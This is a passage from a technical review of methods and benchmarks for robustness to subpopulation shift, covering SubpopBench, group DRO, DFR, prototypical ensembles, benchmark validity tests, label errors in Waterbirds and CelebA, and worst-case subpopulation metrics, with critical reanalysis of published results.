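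Six of the algorithms are methods for group robustness, including group DRO, *Just Train Twice* (JTT) and deep feature reweighting (DFR). Nine come from research on class imbalance. One of these, classifier retraining (CRT), retrains only the last layer of an ERM network, sampling equally from every class. The rest are ERM, three methods that try to learn features that are invariant across groups, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples. The models are a pretrained ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text and a small three-layer network for clinical notes. For Living17, a dataset of animal photographs, the ResNet-50 started from random parameters. The project page now lists a thirteenth dataset.

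### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues describe each input $x$ by its core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three terms:

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

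*Change is Hard* assumes that the core term is the same in training and in use. The other two terms can change, and a classifier that learned their training values will then make mistakes.

Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the bird gives no information. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, but only 26% of all birds are. A water background therefore multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by $0.95/0.26 \approx 3.7$, raising it from 23% to 85%. A land background multiplies it by 0.07, lowering it to 1.6%. In a sharp photograph, the bird determines the label, so knowing the label as well gives no more information about the background, and the attribute term equals one. The formula thus predicts a bias only when the model extracts the core feature imperfectly.

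The four types of shift are four ways in which the training data can differ from the data in use:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute is much more common with one label than in the data as a whole. This distorts the attribute term.
- **Attribute imbalance:** within a label, one value of the attribute is much rarer than another.
- **Class imbalance:** one label is much more common than another. This distorts the class term.
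- **Attribute generalisation:** some values of the attribute are absent from training but occur in use, so the model can't learn the attribute term for them.

According to Yang and colleagues, attribute imbalance also distorts the attribute term and makes the model less confident about examples with the rare value. This doesn't follow from the formula alone. If 5% of both the sick and the healthy patients belong to an ethnic minority, the attribute term for that minority is $0.05/0.05 = 1$, the same as for everybody else. A rare attribute can still harm the learned features, because the model has few examples from which to learn what the disease looks like in those patients.

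### The degree of each shift

For spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use the normalised mutual information between attribute $A$ and label $Y$,

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $I(A;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces the uncertainty about the label. On Waterbirds, the bird type has an entropy of 0.78 bits and the background 0.82 bits, and knowing the background removes 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the bird. The measure is then 0.67, on a scale where 1 means that attribute and label match perfectly.

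SubpopBench measures class imbalance and attribute imbalance as entropy divided by its largest possible value, so 1 means equal proportions. For attribute generalisation, it records only whether the test set contains subpopulations absent from training.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Correlation | Attribute balance | Class balance | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | no |
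| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | no |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | no |
| CXRMultisite | pneumonia on an X-ray | hospital | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | no |
| MultiNLI | relation of two sentences | negation | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | no |
| CivilComments | toxicity | identity mentioned | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | no |
| MIMIC-CXR | no finding on an X-ray | race and gender | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | no |
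| CheXpert | no finding on an X-ray | race and gender | <0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | no |
| MIMICNotes | death, from clinical notes | gender | <0.001 | 0.99 | 0.45 | no |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | setting, such as grass | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | yes |
| ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | background (unlabelled) | – | – | 1.00 | yes |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of animal | none defined | – | – | 1.00 | yes |

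Waterbirds has by far the highest value for spurious correlation, but the measure also depends on how common the label is. In CXRMultisite, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another. That pairing is nearly as strong as the one in Waterbirds, but the value is only 0.13 because fewer than 2% of the X-rays show pneumonia.

Yang and colleagues label six of the twelve datasets as having more than one type of shift. When they average results by type, they assign each dataset to its dominant type.

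### Results without and with attribute labels

In the main experiments, the algorithms had no attribute labels for training or validation, and Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy. The table gives average percentages over all 12 datasets for ERM and five other methods. Reweighting here gives more weight to rare classes, or to rare groups if attribute labels are available.

| Method | No attribute labels, as published | No attribute labels, recalculated | With attribute labels, as published |
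|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 59.9 | 49.2 | 62.0 |
| JTT | 60.1 | 51.9 | 64.2 |
| Reweighting | 63.6 | 55.2 | 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 64.5 | 55.7 | 69.6 |
| CRT | 66.1 | 58.1 | 70.4 |
| DFR | 66.2 | 58.5 | 67.8 |

The published averages are meant to show worst-group accuracy, but they include other measures. For ERM on Living17, the overall table gives 27.7%, which the detailed results list as the average accuracy; the worst accuracy is 5.7%. For ERM on MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite, the overall table gives 80.4% and 50.1%, while the detailed results give worst-group accuracies of 24.2% and 0%. The recalculated column uses the detailed results for these three datasets. This leaves the order of the six methods unchanged but increases DFR's lead over ERM from 6.3 to 9.3 points.

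Without attribute labels, methods designed for groups have to treat each class as a group. Group DRO then increases the weight of whichever class has the higher loss, and DFR refits the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. Their gains therefore come partly from balancing the classes. Sampling equally from every class, with no other change, averaged 64.3% in the published results, almost the same as group DRO's 64.5%.

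The results by dataset fit this explanation. CheXpert, Waterbirds and CelebA, which all have unequal classes, account for 5.8 points of DFR's 6.3-point lead in the published averages. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% with ERM to 75.8% with DFR. On ImageNetBG and Living17, where the classes are equal and there are no attribute labels, reweighting changes nothing, so its scores are identical to ERM's. DFR did slightly worse than ERM on both, and on MultiNLI.

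Yang and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but bring little improvement for attribute imbalance and none for attribute generalisation. Missing attribute labels partly explain the result for attribute imbalance. On MultiNLI, group DRO scored 64.1% without attribute labels, compared with 66.4% for ERM, and 76.0% with them, compared with 66.8% for ERM. On MIMIC-CXR, adding the labels moved group DRO from 1.2 points below ERM to 5.5 points above it.

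The results with attribute labels are optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose those models by worst-group accuracy on the test set to find the best score each algorithm could reach. ERM doesn't use attribute labels in training, so its rise from 59.9% to 62.0% shows the effect of the different selection method. Reweighting gained 7.2 points and group DRO 5.1, which suggests they benefited from the labels themselves. DFR gained only 1.6 points. With attribute labels for the validation set only and no selection on the test set, DFR averaged 67.2%.

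Even with this favourable selection, JTT reached only 72.0% on Waterbirds and group DRO 78.6%, compared with 86.7% and 91.4% in the 2021 comparison by Liu and colleagues. A poor choice among the trained models can't explain these gaps. A more likely cause is that the search covered the learning rate, the batch size and each method's own hyperparameters, but not the penalty on large parameters, which was strong in the earlier Waterbirds experiments with both methods. SubpopBench therefore gives a fair picture of how the methods perform with moderate tuning, but probably underestimates what group DRO and JTT can achieve.

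### Balancing the features or the classifier

DFR and CRT, which both refit only the last layer, had the highest averages without attribute labels. Yang and colleagues then tested separately whether balancing helps the features or the classifier. They trained the features with ordinary sampling, equal sampling from every group, or weights inversely proportional to group size. They trained the classifier on top in the same three ways and compared the combinations. For datasets without attribute labels, they balanced the classes instead of the groups. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points.

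| Type of shift | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier improves performance substantially under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but balancing the features does not help. This agrees with the DFR experiments, in which ERM had learned the core feature but its last layer overweighted the background.

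Yang and colleagues infer from the results for attribute imbalance that ERM's features are not good enough for every type of shift. That would make sense if a rare attribute hurts performance because it has too few examples, as the formula suggests. But the evidence is thin, because the gain is only 1.1 points, while ERM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI alone had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs.

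The results for attribute generalisation are weak evidence about either part of the network. ImageNetBG and Living17 have classes of equal size and no attribute labels, so balancing doesn't change their training data. The classes in NICO++ are also nearly equal in size. Balancing also can't supply examples of an attribute missing from the training data, whereas better features might still help. In another experiment, networks pretrained on larger image collections generally did better on NICO++.

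### Why precision can fall

Worst-group accuracy can rise while the model's positive predictions become less reliable. Among the patients whom a classifier flags as sick, *precision* is the share who really are sick. *Recall* is the share of sick patients whom it flags, which is the same as its accuracy on the sick class. If a fraction $\pi$ of all patients are sick, the recall is $r$ and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the healthy patients, then

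$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are sick. With a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a classifier flags 60 sick and 45 healthy patients, so its precision is 57%. Rebalancing the classes makes it predict "sick" more often. If recall rises to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%, it flags 90 sick and 180 healthy patients. Worst-class accuracy improves from 60% to 80%, but precision falls to 33%. Precision falls because there are nine healthy patients for every sick one, so each extra percentage point in the false-positive rate flags nine more healthy patients, while each extra point of recall flags only one more sick patient.

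CheXpert shows almost the same pattern. Its rarer class is "no finding", which makes up about a tenth of the X-rays. The table compares ERM and DFR without attribute labels, in per cent. The precision reported is that of the class where it is lowest. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the decision threshold.

| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Lowest precision | Area under the ROC curve |
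|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CheXpert | ERM | 41.7 | 88.6 | 42.3 | 85.4 |
| | DFR | 75.8 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 86.0 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 91.0 |
| | DFR | 89.0 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 96.8 |

When the DFR model classifies a CheXpert image as "no finding", it is wrong about 71% of the time. A hospital that used it to decide which patients need no further attention would send home many people with abnormal X-rays. The calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also rose from 5.0% to 25.6%.

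Across the models they trained on several datasets, Yang and colleagues found a negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision, and they call the trade-off fundamental. It isn't universal, since DFR improved both measures on Waterbirds by separating the two classes better. On CheXpert, DFR ranked the X-rays about as well as ERM did, with almost the same area under the ROC curve, but it moved the decision boundary in favour of the rarer class, which trades precision for recall. A developer could probably get much of the same effect by changing the ERM model's decision threshold.

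### Diverse Prototypical Ensembles

Later methods have used the same datasets and splits. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, tested theirs on nine of the twelve datasets, leaving out MIMIC-CXR, MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite. Like DFR, it keeps the features $f(x)$ of an ERM network and uses validation data to fit a new final stage. Instead of a linear layer, that stage has a *prototype* $p_k$ for each class $k$, a point in the feature space, and assigns probabilities by distance:

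$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-D(f(x), p_y)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(-D(f(x), p_k)\big)},$$

where $D$ is a scaled distance between the two vectors after each has been shortened or stretched to length one. The method fits 15 such classifiers one after another and averages their probabilities. Each trains on a different random sample of the validation set with equal classes. A penalty on the inner products between prototypes of the same class pushes them in different directions, so that one might respond to waterbirds on water and another to waterbirds on land.

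To and colleagues also trained a stronger ERM network, with longer training and, for images, more random cropping and flipping. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The types of shift are those Yang and colleagues mark for each dataset.

| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM, SubpopBench | Stronger ERM | Ensemble, no group labels | Ensemble, group labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 77.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
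| CelebA | correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 66.5 | 84.6 | 90.3 |
| MetaShift | correlation | 82.1 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 91.7 |
| MultiNLI | attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 66.5 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| CivilComments | both imbalances | 63.2 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| CheXpert | both imbalances | 41.7 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| ImageNetBG | absent attributes | 76.8 | 86.4 | 88.1 | – |
| NICO++ | absent attributes, both imbalances | 35.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | – |
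| Living17 | absent attributes | 48.0 | 53.3 | 63.0 | – |

Without group labels, the average over the nine datasets rises from 60.0% for the benchmark's ERM to 67.7% for the stronger ERM and 75.6% for the ensemble. Better ordinary training therefore accounts for about half of the improvement overall, and for 33.9 of the 35.1 points on CheXpert.

Compared with the stronger ERM, the ensemble helps most on datasets with a strong shortcut, gaining 16.2 points on Waterbirds and 18.1 on CelebA. On datasets with imbalance but little correlation, the changes are +4.4 on MultiNLI, +1.2 on CheXpert and −0.5 on CivilComments. Group labels double the gain on MultiNLI to 8.8 points, much as they helped group DRO there. To and colleagues report choosing hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation set, so even the results without group labels may have depended on some group labels.

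The gains for absent attributes look like the first real progress on that type, but each has a caveat. On ImageNetBG, the gain over the stronger ERM is only 1.7 points, although the ensemble also reached 87.9% with features trained as in the original benchmark. On NICO++, the score rose from 33.3% to 50.0%, with no variation between runs. A score of 33.3% is impossible with 50 test images, the benchmark's target for each group, so the worst group must be smaller. If it had six images, one more correct answer would account for the whole gain.

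On Living17, the ERM baseline is 48.0%, compared with an average accuracy of 27.7% in the original benchmark. Pretraining may explain the difference. To and colleagues report using a pretrained ResNet-50 for image data, whereas Yang and colleagues trained from scratch on this dataset. Living17 consists of ImageNet photographs, so ImageNet pretraining would already have included the animals that are supposed to be new at test time.

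Ensemble diversity seems to matter less than refitting. On four datasets, increasing the number of prototypes per class from one to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by 3.7% in relative terms, or about three points, and adding more did not help further. The ensemble's average lead over the stronger ERM on those datasets is about 10 points without group labels and 13 with them, so most of the improvement comes from fitting a new final stage to balanced held-out data, as in DFR. Ensembles of linear classifiers did worse than ensembles of prototypes in the same tests, so the distance-based classifier probably also helps.

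## Whether the benchmarks measure reliance on spurious correlations

The best-scoring method in SubpopBench depends on the dataset. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) measured how the worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues correlated between datasets. The scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

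Scores varied about equally on the two datasets, with standard deviations of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so Bell and colleagues rule out the explanation that one dataset has become so easy that it no longer separates the methods. But chance may explain part of the disagreement. In their own experiments on NICO++, three methods averaged 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% over three runs. These averages match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, which suggests that the worst group has only 15 images. A single image would then change a run's score by 6.7 points, more than the standard deviation of 5.8.

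### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass three tests:

- **ERM failure:** a model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over 22 methods.
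- **Convergent validity:** benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly, and dissimilar ones should agree less.

Convergent validity requires a measure of similarity. The mutual information that Yang and colleagues use depends only on how often attribute and label occur together. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with noise, it would stay the same, although no model could use the shortcut any more. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models:

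$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

$X_{\text{wg}}$ and $Y_{\text{wg}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst group in the test set. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with weights inversely proportional to group size. A high $K$ means reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable.

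The published values are probably per-example averages. A total of 1.32 over the 642 test images of waterbirds on land would mean a difference of only 0.2% per image, far too little given how much reweighting helps on Waterbirds. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, CelebA's $K$ of 2.39 means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 11 times the probability that the ERM model does. The factor is 3.7 for Waterbirds, with a $K$ of 1.32, and 0.86 for MultiNLI, with a $K$ of −0.15. On MultiNLI, then, reweighting makes the predictions for the worst group slightly worse.

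In experiments with altered images, $K$ mostly changed as intended. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA, fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, and rose when they added noise to the birds. They also built two datasets to check $K$. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, has the same $K$ as Waterbirds, 1.32. Animals vs. Plants, which has pictures from Asia and Europe, has a $K$ of 0.22, and a linear classifier on pretrained features could not tell its two continents apart.

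### Which benchmarks and methods passed

The table gives the results for ten benchmarks. The last column is the slope of a fitted line. A slope of 0.41 means that the correlation with another benchmark falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. CMNIST is Colored MNIST.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Spread over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
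| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

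Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity, and they accept the other benchmarks. Because the "groups" in ImageNetBG are just its classes, its failure is weak evidence of whether models use the backgrounds. Bell and colleagues also set no numerical thresholds for passing. MetaShift passes with nearly the same spread across methods as Animals vs. Plants, which they designed to have no usable shortcut.

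Reweighting, equal sampling, group DRO and classifier retraining combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. All four had access to group labels in these experiments.

The fitted lines are weak evidence about any single benchmark. Each is fitted to at most ten points, and two of the benchmarks, Waterbirds and Citybirds, contain the same birds in the same proportions, so they were almost certain to agree closely. Bell and colleagues warn that $K$ values from a ResNet-50 and from BERT are not comparable. But MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks, so the lines used for their results must combine values from both models.

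$K$ also reflects class imbalance, not just spurious correlation. CheXpert has a slightly higher $K$ than Waterbirds, although race and gender barely predict its label. Its classes differ greatly in size, and reweighting by group also balances the classes. In SubpopBench, class balancing alone was enough to produce DFR's large gain on CheXpert. A high $K$ therefore shows that balancing helps the worst group, whether the cause is a shortcut or a rare class.

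The negative value for MultiNLI is similarly ambiguous. In the 2019 comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting didn't help on MultiNLI either, but group DRO did. Bell and colleagues recomputed $K$ with group DRO in place of reweighting and found a correlation of 0.97 between the new and original values. But many of those values come from altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, so a large change on MultiNLI alone might barely affect the correlation.

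### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer with a new dataset compute its $K$, find the accepted benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They compared this approach with choosing the method that did best on average across all benchmarks (group DRO) or across only the accepted ones (equal sampling).

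Equal sampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, and its average over all nine was 0.7 points higher. The method from the closest benchmark beat equal sampling on five of eight datasets and tied on one. Its average was still 0.5 points lower because it scored 72.3% on MetaShift, where equal sampling scored 80.0%.

One of the nine datasets was Dollar Street, which has photographs of household objects from around the world, sorted into 42 classes and grouped by region. Worst-group accuracy was 58.65% with group DRO, 58.81% with equal sampling and 59.25% with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. Focal loss had been chosen using results from the closest benchmark, NICO++, where its lead over equal sampling may have been a single answer out of 45. Its 0.6-point gain over group DRO on Dollar Street is too small to show that the recipe works.

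Dollar Street's low $K$ suggests that shortcuts are not the main reason the network does badly in some regions, so a method designed against them may be the wrong remedy.

The tests and the reweighted model both require group labels, which Bell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Anyone who can compute $K$ could also compare a few methods directly on the new dataset, which takes more computation but doesn't depend on a line fitted to ten benchmarks. Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, even though it passes their tests, because its binary gender attribute may harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

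### Wrong labels in Waterbirds and CelebA

Wrong labels can also make a benchmark mismeasure a model. Waterbirds takes its two labels from the species names in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset. According to Liu and colleagues, gulls, pelicans, mallards and some others count as waterbirds, and all remaining species count as landbirds. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of the species names are wrong, or roughly 470 of the 11,788 images. A gull listed as the wrong species of gull is still a waterbird, so the error rate for the two broad labels is probably much lower.

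Even a low rate of label errors matters for the best methods. The highest Waterbirds accuracy in the comparison by To and colleagues, 94.1%, leaves about 38 errors in a group of 642 test images. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about six of those 38 errors could be due to wrong labels. In the training set, 1% would be 48 images, almost as many as there are images of waterbirds on land.

Wu, Bezold and colleagues asked two people to independently label 1,000 CelebA images (*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, 2022). The two labelers disagreed about blond hair in 101 images and about gender in 23. CelebA also contains duplicate photographs. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicates, the original labels conflict about blond hair in 112 and about gender in 12.

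Conflicts are more common among blond labels, which are rarer. The pairs include 1,606 images labelled blond, so 7% of the blond labels contradict the label of an identical face, compared with 1.3% of the others. The disagreement between the two annotators also suggests that many faces have no clearly correct label, since dark blond shades into light brown.

A low rate of labelling errors in a large group can put many wrongly labelled examples into a small one. The CelebA test set has 7,535 men labelled as not blond and 180 labelled as blond. If annotators had wrongly marked one in 400 of the non-blond men as blond, those 19 men would make up about a tenth of the smaller group, and a classifier that identified everyone's hair colour correctly would score only about 90% on it. The best methods score about 90% on CelebA's worst group, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes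 from the models and how much from the labels.

Errors in the gender labels could have the same effect. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labelled male and judged 4.2% of those labels to be wrong. At that rate, about 2,900 women in the training set would be labelled male. If these women were blond as often as other women, they would make up half of the 1,387 "blond men". The true number may be much smaller, because the duplicate images rarely have conflicting gender labels.

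Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for only one attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, and a network trained on the corrected labels was more accurate than earlier work had reported. Correcting the blond-hair labels might change the ranking of methods as well as their scores. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) describes a reversal on ImageNet, where NASNet can appear better than ResNet-18 on the original labels but is worse on the corrected ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* still used the blond-hair task in 2026, though it noted that the labels are inconsistent.

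### Searching for weak subsets with many models

Worst-group accuracy can reveal failures only on groups that someone has defined. OODSelect searches for subsets on which models do poorly by comparing many models, without using attribute labels. It starts from a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models that do better on data like their training data usually also do better on data from a new source, such as another hospital. Some researchers take this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since a model that gained accuracy through a shortcut should lose it where the shortcut fails.

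Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that the pattern can reverse within large parts of the new data. They train $N$ different models and record the ordinary accuracy $a_i$ of each. They also record $Z_{ij}$, which is 1 if model $i$ classifies new example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Each new example gets a selection weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and OODSelect looks for the weights that minimise

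$$\text{corr}\!\left(a_i,\; \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j}{\sum_j s_j}\right) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The correlation is computed across the models, after a transformation that stretches accuracies near 0 and 1. The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size $S$. Examples that weaker models classify correctly and stronger models misclassify lower the correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues then check the selected subset on models not used in the selection.

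The table lists the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation below −0.3. The percentages follow from the counts.

| New data | Examples | Largest subset | Share | Models trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
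| Objects from a new photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over all the new data but −0.60 within the subset of 55,000 images. The positive correlation therefore comes from the other 23% of the images. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero. The reversal also held, though less strongly, when the models used to select the subset and the models used to check the result came from different families of networks.

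A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size, so −0.60 could mean that stronger models lose 20 points on the subset or only one. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This only ranks the models, so a hospital can't work out from it how many more diagnoses would be wrong.

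The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations. They argue that label noise is not responsible because the result for the most misclassified examples is near zero, but that comparison uses only examples that nearly every model gets wrong. If an X-ray has the wrong label and the models differ in skill, the better ones will contradict the label more often, which also produces a negative correlation. Differences in how hospitals label borderline cases could have the same effect on a larger scale.

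There is limited evidence about what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of examples had a condition in one lung-lining category, compared with 61% in all the new data. For ordinary photographs, language models generated inconsistent descriptions. The search also requires hundreds or thousands of trained models per dataset, although Salaudeen and colleagues have published the subsets for others to use.

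### Evaluating every subpopulation above a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, need only one model, but they require recorded attributes. The developer chooses a set of attributes $Z$, such as age and race, and a minimum share $\alpha$ of the population. Let $\mu(z)$ be the expected loss for examples with attributes $z$. The score is the highest average loss over all subpopulations that depend only on $Z$ and make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data:

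$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\mu(Z)].$$

As in CVaR DRO, the result is an average over the worst fraction $\alpha$, but of the expected losses $\mu(Z)$ instead of the losses of individual examples. If a model has an error rate of 5%, the worst 5% of individual examples are its errors, so every such model would score 100% error. Averaging over examples with the same attributes avoids this problem.

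For example, when $Z$ is bird type and background and the training proportions are used as the population, the group errors of Liu and colleagues' ERM model give a worst-case error of 27.4% for $\alpha = 1\%$, 26.9% for 5%, 15.3% for 10% and 9.5% for 20%. A developer who accepts at most 10% error can conclude that every subpopulation defined by bird type and background that makes up at least 18% of the data meets the limit. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness, and a smaller threshold means a more robust model.

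The method becomes more useful when $Z$ has too many values to list as groups. One example is a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin from genetic, demographic and clinical data. Its errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than the averages for age or race alone suggest. They set $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5% of the data. The score covers every subpopulation of that size defined by the chosen attributes, including ones not listed in advance.

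With continuous attributes, almost no two patients have the same $z$, so the developer has to estimate $\mu(z)$. Li and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the loss from $Z$ on one part of the data, then compute the tail average on another part, correcting for errors in the regression. The result can't reveal failures along attributes missing from $Z$.

### When the relation between inputs and labels changes

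Worst-group accuracy and $W_\alpha$ both assume that only proportions change, but results on tabular data about people and traffic suggest that this is often false. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place or period and tested them in another. They split the drop in accuracy into a part due to a different mix of inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and labels. To separate the two, they reweighted both datasets towards inputs that are common in each, and counted any remaining difference in how the inputs predict the label as a change in the relation.

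The paper reports 169 pairs of places or periods with a drop of more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop, although its introduction gives 80%. The table shows seven cases. $R^2$ measures how well accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on the new data, with 1 for a perfect fit.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Drop in accuracy (points) | Due to changed relation | $R^2$ |
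|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (simulated shift) | mostly younger people | mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

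When the relation between features and labels changed, the model that did better on the original data often did not do better on the new data. Methods that correct for imbalance did about as well as XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the new location helped considerably.

Worst-group accuracy can remain a lower bound on a model's accuracy even when the relation between an attribute and the label changes. On Waterbirds, the chance that a bird over water is a waterbird depends on the mix of groups, and accuracy on any mix is at least the worst-group accuracy. This guarantee fails when the inputs within a group change. Suppose a model predicts a high income for managers and a low income for everyone else, and one group consists of men with low incomes. If 5% of these men in California are managers, the model classifies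 95% of them correctly. If 20% of these men in Puerto Rico are managers, it classifies only 80% correctly, and no mixture of the Californian groups would have revealed this drop. In the actual data, college-educated people in jobs such as management and education showed some of the largest differences between the two places.

Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that missing variables, such as the local economy, cause most of these changes. They expect fewer such changes with images and text, where a person can usually infer the label from the input alone, unless the labels are very noisy. The blond-hair labels in CelebA may be an exception, because other annotators might draw the line between blond and brown differently. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* points out that a group can also look different in use simply because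 the training sample was too small to cover its variety, as with the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

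## Several shortcuts, many classes and badly drawn groups

Most of the experiments so far had two classes and one known shortcut that the network learned early in training. Real data can contain several shortcuts, and developers may have labels for an attribute that has little to do with the errors. Four studies tested how well the methods work when one of those earlier conditions does not hold.

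### A shortcut learned late

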